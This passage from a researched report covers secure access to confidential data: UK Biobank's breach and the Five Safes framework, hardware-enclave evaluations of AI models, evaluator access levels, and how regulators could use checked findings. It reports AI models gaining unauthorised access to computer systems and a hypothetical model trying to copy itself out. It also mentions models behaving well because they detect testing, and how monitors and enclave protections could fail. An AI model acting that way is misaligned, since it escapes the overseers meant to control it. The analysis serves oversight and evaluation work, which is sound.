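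According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the platform needed outside assurance of its security and approval from the bodies that supply health records before it could reopen. Institutions also had to show that their researchers had completed training and that finished projects had deleted their data. This requirement gives UK Biobank much more leverage over institutions than a reminder letter does, because they can't resume work until they comply.

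The platform was still closed in mid-September. On 22 October Collins said an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met the requirements, but that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and health data bodies (Caixin, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*, 2026). On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" on 16 December. It is unclear whether any researchers had regained access by early December, or whether the manual check had started.

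The delay harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Researchers told UK Biobank about threatened thesis deadlines, missed conferences and funded projects that had stopped. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months, which gives researchers more time with the data but doesn't help a student whose funding has run out. Introducing the check before the incident would also have slowed researchers down, but it would probably have disrupted them less than closing the platform to everyone.

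### How UK Biobank answered the five questions

The committee set out how the original access procedures matched the Five Safes. The right-hand column below shows what each answer left uncertain.

| | UK Biobank's answer | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | It approved only health research in the public interest | Whether anyone used the data for something else later |
| People | It vetted all researchers | Whether the person using an account was the one it had vetted |
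| Settings | It supplied data under a contract with strict security requirements | Whether the institution kept its promises |
| Data | It de-identified the data | Whether someone who knew a participant could recognise the record |
| Outputs | It reviewed researchers' publications | What researchers took out and never published |

The last answer doesn't describe output checking. Reviewing publications may reveal a table with small cells, but only after the table is public. It also can't reveal that a file was stolen, because a thief has no reason to publish a paper based on it.

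The committee's defence, that the technology behind today's secure platforms didn't exist in 2012, is only partly persuasive. No facility at the time could have served thousands of researchers worldwide with data on this scale, but the ONS had been running a laboratory with checked outputs for years. After UK Biobank opened a platform in 2021, it let researchers keep downloading most of the data for another three years.

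The answers also depended on each other more than the table shows. Relaxing one control because the others are strict is safe only if the others work. At UK Biobank, the controls on settings and people both relied on institutions honouring a contract. When somebody at a hospital shared a login, the vetting and the contract both failed, and there was no output check to catch the result.

### Does the framework need a minimum standard?

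In 2020, the Australian researchers Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts argued in *Not fit for Purpose* that the Five Safes is fundamentally flawed. They objected, among other things, that it uses the language of safety but gives no one a way to prefer strong technical protection to weak. A data holder can call an output "safe" whether software blocked every risky file or researchers promised to follow the rules.

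UK Biobank illustrates this problem. It had an answer to every Five Safes question, and the framework contains no test that its answer on outputs would have failed. In March 2026, before the sales came to light, the campaign group medConfidential observed in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

Defenders reply that the framework was never meant to do what critics expect of it. Green and Ritchie see it as a way to organise decisions, with the standard set by the people who make them. On this view, UK Biobank used the framework badly.

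There is a good case for that view. UK Biobank sent out detailed, dated health records with roughly the controls that Green and Ritchie would put on a much less detailed licensed file. Anyone who compared its answers to the five questions should have seen the mismatch.

*Trust without safeguards*, an article on the BMJ Group's website, similarly defends British practice. It calls UK Biobank an outlier and says well-run services have long separated access to data from the release of results, because researchers aren't experts in disclosure risk.

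Experts had agreed for two decades that outputs need independent review, but no one had the job of requiring it of UK Biobank. About 100 secure environments for health data now operate in the UK without mandatory standards, according to Jefferson and Smith (2026) in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*. They want independent accreditation, and point out that Scotland already accredits its safe havens and that the UK Statistics Authority accredits facilities for non-health data. Jefferson directs DARE UK, which developed one of the standards they recommend, but their argument for accreditation doesn't depend on choosing that standard.

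The framework is therefore too weak to rely on by itself, as its critics say, though its defenders are right that a numerical score isn't the remedy. An accreditor could have found the problem at UK Biobank by asking one yes-or-no question, whether somebody other than the researcher reviews each file before it leaves. Fixed requirements of this kind would still leave room for judgement about which results are safe. They would also cost money, and a small facility might struggle to meet them.

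### What the five questions leave out

Culnane and his co-authors also object that the framework treats disclosure risk as fixed and doesn't require holders to reassess it. The data became riskier after leaving UK Biobank. Researchers accumulated copies, some copies reached public websites, and better AI models may make it easier to match records with other information. The committee now wants a statistical study of re-identification that considers such models. Defenders can fairly answer that the framework lets a holder repeat the five questions every year. But reassessment is much less useful once hundreds of institutions have copies, because the holder can no longer change the settings or reduce the detail.

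Their third objection is that the framework is disconnected from the law. UK Biobank assured participants that the exposed data contained no "personally identifying information", such as names, addresses or exact dates of birth. Rocher and Morley reply that British law defines personal data more broadly. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, data are personal if somebody could re-identify people in them using public resources and standard investigative techniques. The framework's question about safe data does ask whether a disclosure risk remains, so removing names doesn't fully answer it. Still, a data holder could work through all five questions without finding out what its legal duties are.

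Bailie and Gong are more sympathetic to the framework, but their analysis suggests another gap. They treat the Five Safes as a special case of contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Judging that requires considering who sends the information, whom it describes, who receives it and on what terms.

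The Five Safes has a question about the people who receive the data but none about the organisation that sends the data. The omission is understandable because the framework began inside a statistical office, where staff could take the organisation's legal duties and expertise for granted. UK Biobank, however, was a charity that judged its own safeguards. None of the five questions covered whether it could detect a breach, whether it could reach its participants, or how quickly its board would hear of a breach, and the full board learned of the sales a week after the anonymous email.

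The Five Safes has no separate question about the people described by the data either. A data holder can consider their expectations when it decides whether a project is appropriate, as the ONS did when it consulted an ethics committee on its study of illness and pay. But that happens before access begins. UK Biobank's participants first heard about the sales from a notice on its website or from the news, and UK Biobank didn't finish sending emails and letters to the 425,000 it could contact until 7 May. Its committee found that this timing caused more dissatisfaction than anything else.

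By 22 May, 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Another 109 hadn't yet decided. The low number suggests that most participants still wanted the research to continue, though some may not have read the letter, and withdrawing couldn't bring back copies that other people already had.

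## How have outsiders tested AI models without receiving the weights?

In 2026 two organisations tested one of Google's AI models without receiving its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and without showing Google their test questions. They used a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove which code ran. (A "data enclave", by contrast, is a research facility.) The method has worked on one small model, but developers can still refuse to take part.

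### Two secrets in one test

In a trusted research environment only the data holder has much to hide. When outsiders test an AI model, both sides do.

The developer wants to protect the weights because they cost a great deal to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards or sell it. The evaluator wants to protect the test questions because a later model trained on them may score well from having seen the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

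An evaluator usually sends questions through the developer's online service, which receives them as readable text. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't check whether it does. Google says such promises have long kept outside questions confidential. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the weights, but developers rarely agree. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to keep its questions secret.

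### How an enclave keeps both secrets

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician at the cloud company who examined the memory would see only scrambled data.

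The chip also calculates fingerprints of the software as it loads. These are short codes that change if anybody alters the software, even slightly. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, and outsiders compare them with those of the software they expect. This process, called attestation, is useful only if somebody has examined the expected software, because a genuine chip will also sign the fingerprint of a program that leaks secrets.

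With these two features, a developer and an evaluator can run a test as follows:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other privileges.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed report and checks the fingerprints.
3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections, along with the code that will use them.
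4. Each side reviews the code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
5. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The code can be secret too, since a developer's program for running its model may reveal how the model works. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which can't send anything out of the enclave.

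Each side can also give the other a mock version of its model or questions to practise on, much like OpenSAFELY's dummy data. In a research facility, a checker can look at both the confidential records and the output. The main difference in an enclave test is that neither side may see everything, so most of the checking has to happen before the run, when both sides approve the code.

Using an enclave still requires trust. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer could together defeat its protection, as could anyone who obtained the chip's secrets or found a flaw in the software. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves, for example by measuring side effects of a chip's operation that reveal what it is processing.

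### A rehearsal with nothing to hide

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

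The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing and approving the computation.

The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture (how its parts fit together), which no developer would allow for a secret model. The trial also didn't show whether the method would work on a cluster of many processors, where the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model.

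### Testing Gemini without seeing it

The first tests with real secrets on both sides came two years later. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is small and which Google had already released to the public.

AVERI, an American non-profit that works on auditing AI, ran one evaluation using prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation, using its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

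According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. PySyft is OpenMined's software for submitting and approving code.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret weights) |
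| Test material | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| What the evaluator couldn't see | Nothing that was really secret | The weights and some of Google's code |
| What the developer couldn't see | Nothing that was really secret | The prompts and responses |

The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues shows that the tests ran, but it gives no scores, so readers can't tell how safely the model behaved. Its authors come from Google, OpenMined and the organisations that took part, all of which have an interest in the method's success, but they acknowledge three weaknesses.

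The first concerns code approval. Nobody outside Google could inspect all of its program, because rewriting it to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work. The uninspected code could in principle copy the prompts and send them to Google. AVERI knowingly accepted this risk.

The other two concern attestation. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because each build includes a private signing key. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report about what was running. An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the machine, but here Google owned the machine, helped to verify it, and was also the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from. There is no sign that Google misused this position, but the evaluators' protection rested partly on trusting it. A cloud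 run by a third party, as in 2024, would be more convincing.

The test also used only a single processor, while the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters of processors next. They don't report any attempt to break the protection. The evaluators tested the model only by prompting it and couldn't look at its internal workings.

The tests also didn't settle who should check the model's outputs. AVERI's staff had to decrypt and judge the responses themselves because Google wasn't allowed to read them. But a response to a prompt about biological weapons could itself be dangerous. An enclave releases whatever the two sides agreed to release and can't recognise hazardous text. In a trusted research environment, somebody would read the response before it was released.

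Even a description of the test set-up can reveal something about a model's size. According to the technical report, the processor had 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights had to fit in that memory and each took at least one byte, the model had at most about 80 billion weights. Google may not mind revealing this, but a developer that keeps its models' size secret would need to check the published report as well as the test results.

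### Looking inside the model

Responses alone may not show whether a model behaved well because it is safe or because it detected that it was being tested. An evaluator can learn more from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a prompt.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a way to inspect activations inside an enclave, designed by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose commercial platform Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in presenting it favourably. The evaluator can record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, trace which parts of the model handle a prompt, and measure how sensitive the response is to each part of the prompt. Controls restrict and monitor what the evaluator exports.

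The export controls are needed because activations are so numerous. If an evaluator records one layer that produces 8,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), 500 prompts of 200 tokens each produce 800 million numbers. No human could check them, and in bulk they might help somebody copy the model. But if the evaluator has a program that uses activations to estimate whether the model is lying, the enclave could run it and export one score per prompt. Five hundred scores are much easier to check and reveal far less about the model.

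Pour Demain tested the inspection tools on GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight processors. Switching on the enclave's protection slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the inspection tools running. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their own method at under 5%, but took that figure from an article by Nvidia, which makes the processors.

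Most of the extra delay comes from the way the tools run the model. Normally the graphics processor replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each token, which needs little communication with the rest of the computer. The tools can't copy activations during a replay, so the computer has to send the instructions one at a time. The enclave encrypts this traffic, so sending more of it adds delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think developers could avoid some of the delay by using recordings for the layers that nobody is inspecting.

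The 33.4% figure understates the total overhead because it compares inspection inside an enclave with inspection outside one, and inspection is itself slow. In a more detailed set of timings, apparently from a different model, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the inspection tools, and 2.168 seconds with both the tools and the enclave's protection, nearly five times as long as normal. That slowdown would matter for a service with millions of users but is probably acceptable for a test of a few thousand prompts.

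McCann-Sayles and Verma also say that evaluators would know they were testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights it uses in its products and proves that it uses them. An enclave can show that it loaded a particular file, but not that the developer's customers are using the same file.

### How much should an evaluator see?

The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to a model but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Tlaie works for Pour Demain and is responsible for its enclave design.

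| Level | What the evaluator can do | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read responses | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internals, such as certain activations | Substantial | A model that is significantly more capable |
| AL3 (white-box) | See all internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

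In the Gemini evaluations, AVERI and Singapore's institute had black-box access to the model. Pour Demain's design would give evaluators much of what the higher access levels require without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues mention such tools as one reason a developer might agree to AL3.

The main argument for deeper access is that it makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack because of a filter that an attacker could later remove, and an evaluator who sees only the refusal can't tell what the model would do without the filter. Deeper access also lets evaluators check a developer's claims about its own tests.

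The argument against such access is that evaluators could leak what they learn. Even with grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably control these risks with the safeguards that other industries use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. UK Biobank's experience with borrowed logins suggests that such safeguards work only if somebody enforces them.

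Evaluators need time as well as access. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with full access for three days may learn less than one with limited access for a month, because complicated tests take time to design, debug and repeat.

### RUSI's matrix of risks

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the British defence and security think tank RUSI tried to match each kind of access with what could go wrong. The paper draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project, although the authors say the views aren't necessarily Google's.

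Each rating describes how much a kind of access contributes to a risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes little. The table below shows part of the matrix. A dash means the matrix has no rating for that entry.

| What the evaluator gets | Theft of the model | Tampering with it | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
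|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Permission to read internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Permission to change internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings don't measure the extra danger of giving an evaluator access. Sending prompts is rated "high" for defeating safeguards, but any customer can send prompts once a model is on sale. An evaluator adds little to that risk unless they test the model before release or with its filters removed.

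The last row matters for output checking. Hurel and colleagues consider results one of the less risky things to share overall, but rate them "high" for accidental exposure because other people could learn what to try from a list of successful attacks. A report on the model can therefore be unsafe to publish even if the weights stay inside an enclave.

To guard against theft, the paper recommends enclaves, no-export environments and a review of each evaluator's activity logs. It also recommends contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. The paper describes its ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

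Hurel and colleagues limited the matrix to evaluation companies and independent researchers, deliberately leaving out government regulators and law enforcement. The ratings and recommended contracts can't simply be applied to regulators, which have legal powers and duties that contractors lack.

### A developer can say no

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it. It was the first Anthropic model the institute hadn't been able to evaluate before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. Similar American organisations did get access. Anthropic hadn't publicly explained the decision when ITPro reported it. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*,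 wrote that the decision had raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

Despite the refusal, the British government said that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies hadn't confirmed the request when Kelly wrote.

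An enclave might persuade a developer that fears losing its weights, but it wouldn't help when a government wants to test the model first. Outsiders don't know whether concern about secrets affected the decision on Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, so such concerns had evidently been manageable before.

### A legal right to see a company's data

The EU's *Digital Services Act* (2022) already requires some companies to open confidential data to outsiders. Under Article 40, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

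A national regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator, rather than the company, approves the researchers and sends the company the request. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also need the data for their research and promise to publish the results free of charge. These conditions are similar to the British ones for access to government records, but here the data belong to a private company that may not want to share them.

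A company can object within 15 days if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then suggest another way to provide the data, or offer other data that would serve the purpose, and the regulator decides whether to accept. To protect a trade secret, for example, a company might propose that researchers work in a secure facility instead of downloading the data.

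The route for approved researchers opened only in October 2025, so it is more useful as an example of how to write such a law than as evidence of how well one works. It covers platforms' data, not the weights of AI models. A similar law for AI would have to say what evaluators may inspect and who pays for the enclave. It would also have to set how much time evaluators get before a release, since Article 40 deals with services that are already running.

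## Could checked findings let a regulator act on an AI safety report?

A regulator could open an investigation based on a checked finding, but would usually need more to impose a penalty. A checked finding is a conclusion about confidential material that someone has reviewed to remove anything that must stay confidential. These findings suit narrow factual disputes, such as whether a developer reported its own test results correctly. They are less useful for broad judgements about how dangerous a model is, because outsiders can't assess the reasoning without the evidence.

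### An invented complaint

In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes a risk report on a new model. In one test, staff posed as people who wanted to make a biological weapon and counted how often the model gave them dangerous help. The developer reports 6 failures in 1,200 runs, or 0.5%. An employee tells the regulator that the developer left out another 300 runs in which the model did much worse. The Five Safes framework was not designed for this kind of dispute.

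The test logs would settle the matter, because they record every prompt, response and grade. But they also contain the dangerous responses and details of how the developer builds its models. The developer won't hand over a copy, so reviewers examine them inside a secure facility. They count 84 failures in 1,500 runs, or 5.6%, about 11 times the published rate. The 300 missing runs account for 78 of the failures.

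The five questions help to plan such a review, although the answers differ from those in a statistical office. The project is an enforcement inquiry, which the Census Bureau prohibits in its research centres. That ban protects people and firms that gave information on the promise that it would be used only for statistics. No such promise covers a developer's test logs, so the regulator needn't copy the ban. It should still limit the reviewers to checking whether the logs support the published figure. Otherwise, the developer could reasonably fear a search through all its research.

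The reviewers need experience of testing AI models, and at least one needs to know enough biology to recognise a dangerous answer. Nobody who works for the developer or a competitor, or who hopes to join one soon, should take part.

For the setting, Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries use, including on-site document rooms, escorts and staff screening. If the room is in the developer's offices, an escort who sees which files the reviewers open might guess what the employee told them. Letting reviewers take the logs to their own offices is also risky. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR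 had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses.

A third-party facility would avoid the first problem and reduce the second, though it would become a target itself. Its staff should also close reviewers' accounts as soon as the work ends. Hurel and colleagues include stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose among their seven categories of risk.

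The question about data is the hardest, because the reviewers have to know that the logs are complete, and a developer can miss some even when it is looking for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

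In the invented case, the reviewers could compare the logs with records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the computing time charged to the project. If the team supplied logs for 1,200 runs but used enough computing for 1,500, the reviewers would know to ask for the rest. They also need to know which version of the model the team tested, because a modified version may behave quite differently from the one on sale.

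### Which results may leave

The reviewers might want to take out any of five things:

| Possible output | May it leave? | What the regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "The published figure does not match the logs" | Yes, unless it would expose the employee | Demand an explanation or open a formal investigation |
| A rounded count of failed runs | Usually | Judge how serious the misstatement is |
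| A paraphrased example | Sometimes, after a specialist has read it | Understand what kind of failure the developer left out |
| A hazardous transcript | No | Send its own specialist to read it in the facility |
| The model weights | No | Nothing that it couldn't do by having the model tested inside |

The first output resembles the sign and significance results that American research centres release after a lighter review, because it omits the size of the difference. It would be better if it also gave the direction, such as "The failure rate in the logs is higher than the published rate", because a mismatch alone could mean that somebody typed 6 instead of 7. If the figures match, the reviewers should be able to release that too, because the developer deserves to be cleared.

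The count lets a regulator tell a slip from a serious misstatement. Under the rounding rules in the American centres, 84 failures in 1,500 runs would become 80 in 1,500. The regulator could still work out that the true rate was between about 4.8% and 5.9%, which is almost as useful as the exact count. Rounding also makes it harder to match the count to an internal spreadsheet that only a few people had seen.

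It doesn't hide the missing runs. Anyone could subtract the published figures from the rounded ones and find about 74 failures in about 300 runs. A statistical office would treat those 300 as an implicit sample and might refuse the release. But this investigation is about the missing runs, and runs aren't people whose privacy needs protecting. The subtraction matters only if very few employees knew about the missing runs. In that case, the reviewers could release a vaguer statement, such as "the failure rate was above 4%", without the number of runs.

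A paraphrase such as "the model gave a detailed answer to a request it should have refused" is safe, but the regulator would learn little from it. Adding what the user said to persuade the model would explain the failure better, but other people might use it to get the same answer.

The weights can stay where they are because the dispute is about tests that have already happened. If the reviewers suspected that somebody had altered the logs, they could repeat the test inside a hardware enclave, as outside evaluators did with one of Google's models. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the result wouldn't be exactly 5.6%, but with 1,500 independent runs under the same conditions it would usually fall between about 4.4% and 6.8%, far above 0.5%.

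### Danger doesn't depend on the number of records

Output checkers ask how many people are behind a number because a larger group usually hides its members better. This reasoning fails for hazardous knowledge, because a working instruction for making a toxin is as dangerous in one transcript as in 10,000. A rule requiring at least ten records would allow the instruction to be released once ten transcripts contained it, and the repetition might reassure a reader that it was correct.

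Differential privacy wouldn't help either. It can hide something that appears in only one transcript, but not something that many transcripts share. If 500 transcripts contain the same instruction, removing one barely changes a summary of them, so the summary could reveal the instruction without violating differential privacy.

The usual rules can also be too strict. The American centres would have researchers replace a count of 6 with "N < 15", which protects people but would make no sense for test runs. If a developer reports that its model never tried to copy itself out of the company's systems, but the logs show one attempt in 10,000 runs, the regulator needs to know about that attempt.

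So a checker has to read the output and judge what somebody could do with it, which is closer to principles-based checking than to applying thresholds. This needs at least two kinds of expertise, since a biologist may not recognise a trade secret and an AI engineer may not recognise a dangerous step in a laboratory method. The checker also has to consider earlier releases, because ten paraphrased examples could each leave out a different step and together supply them all, much as separate tables can together reveal a person's record.

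### METR and the evidence that Anthropic withheld

Something close to a checked finding already exists. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report*, and METR reviewed parts of the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the risk that models would cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training.

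They said that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers learned that the withheld evidence was unfavourable, but not what it was. A regulator could reasonably have cited that statement when asking Anthropic about its monitoring.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, whereas the reviewers in the invented case compare a report with the original logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions.

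METR had more access for its next assessment, but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

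METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning. That second judgement might give a regulator a reason to act, but it would be hard to defend without the evidence behind it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence in the main assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

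Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, against relying on verdicts of this kind. She has worked on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' scientific judgement. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a good investigation from a poor one, and a company can choose evaluators who are too friendly. She adds that publishing the evidence lets companies learn from one another's safety work and independent scientists join the discussion.

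Her objection applies much less to the invented complaint. Counting 84 failures in a log takes some judgement about what qualifies as a failure, but far less than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a second team could repeat the count in the same room. Checked findings are therefore much better for showing that a published number is wrong than for showing that a model is safe.

In late November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the omitted material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

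Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy of the assessment by 11 December. Byrne argued, fairly, that a company can have a good reason not to publish something and still show it to a committee in confidence. A secure reading room might satisfy both sides, since the members or their advisers could read the assessment there without being sent a copy.

### The developer can't be the only checker

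The Census Bureau can check results from its own data because it usually has little to gain from suppressing a correct one. In the invented case, the developer is both the owner of the secrets and the accused. If it alone decided what could be released, it could call the 300 missing runs a trade secret.

But the developer knows better than anyone which details would help a competitor. For example, the name of an internal testing tool may reveal a project unknown outside the company, even if the number of runs may be harmless. The developer should therefore propose redactions and give reasons, and somebody else should decide. European law already works roughly this way when an online platform objects to a researcher's request for data.

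METR has done part of this job. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the full and the redacted drafts and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered both the argument and the redactions in a later report. In both cases METR could comment on Anthropic's choices but not overrule them.

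A short statement about the redactions can be useful in itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that unless the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A regulator's checker could make a similar statement about every finding. If the checker withheld something that weakened the case against the developer, the checker would have to say so in the statement too.

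Some critics doubt that METR could be the checker. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

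The point about authority is the strongest. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in print is some evidence that social ties haven't silenced it, but Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. This may be tolerable when a company volunteers for a review, but not when it is accused of misleading the public.

The regulator should therefore appoint and pay the checker, and the developer should have no power to dismiss them. The regulator could still hire people from METR or a similar organisation, because few others have the skills, if they declared their ties and anyone with close ties did not take part. The regulator could recover the cost through a fee on all large developers, so that no checker depended on the goodwill of the company under review.

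### How a finding could expose the employee

Count thresholds can protect the identity of the person who reported the problem, although they don't work for hazardous knowledge. Perhaps 60 people at the developer could open the main test logs, but only four knew about the 300 missing runs. If the regulator announces only that the published failure rate is too low, any of the 60 might have complained, but if it announces that the developer left out 300 runs, the developer has four suspects. A checker who required at least ten possible sources would pass the first statement and stop the second.

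Two statements that are safe separately can also be revealing when combined. Suppose 12 people worked on the test and 15 attended the meeting where managers decided to leave out the runs, but only two did both. A finding based on the test records would pass the threshold of ten, and so would one based on the meeting. If the developer could tell that the complaint relied on both, it would have only two suspects.

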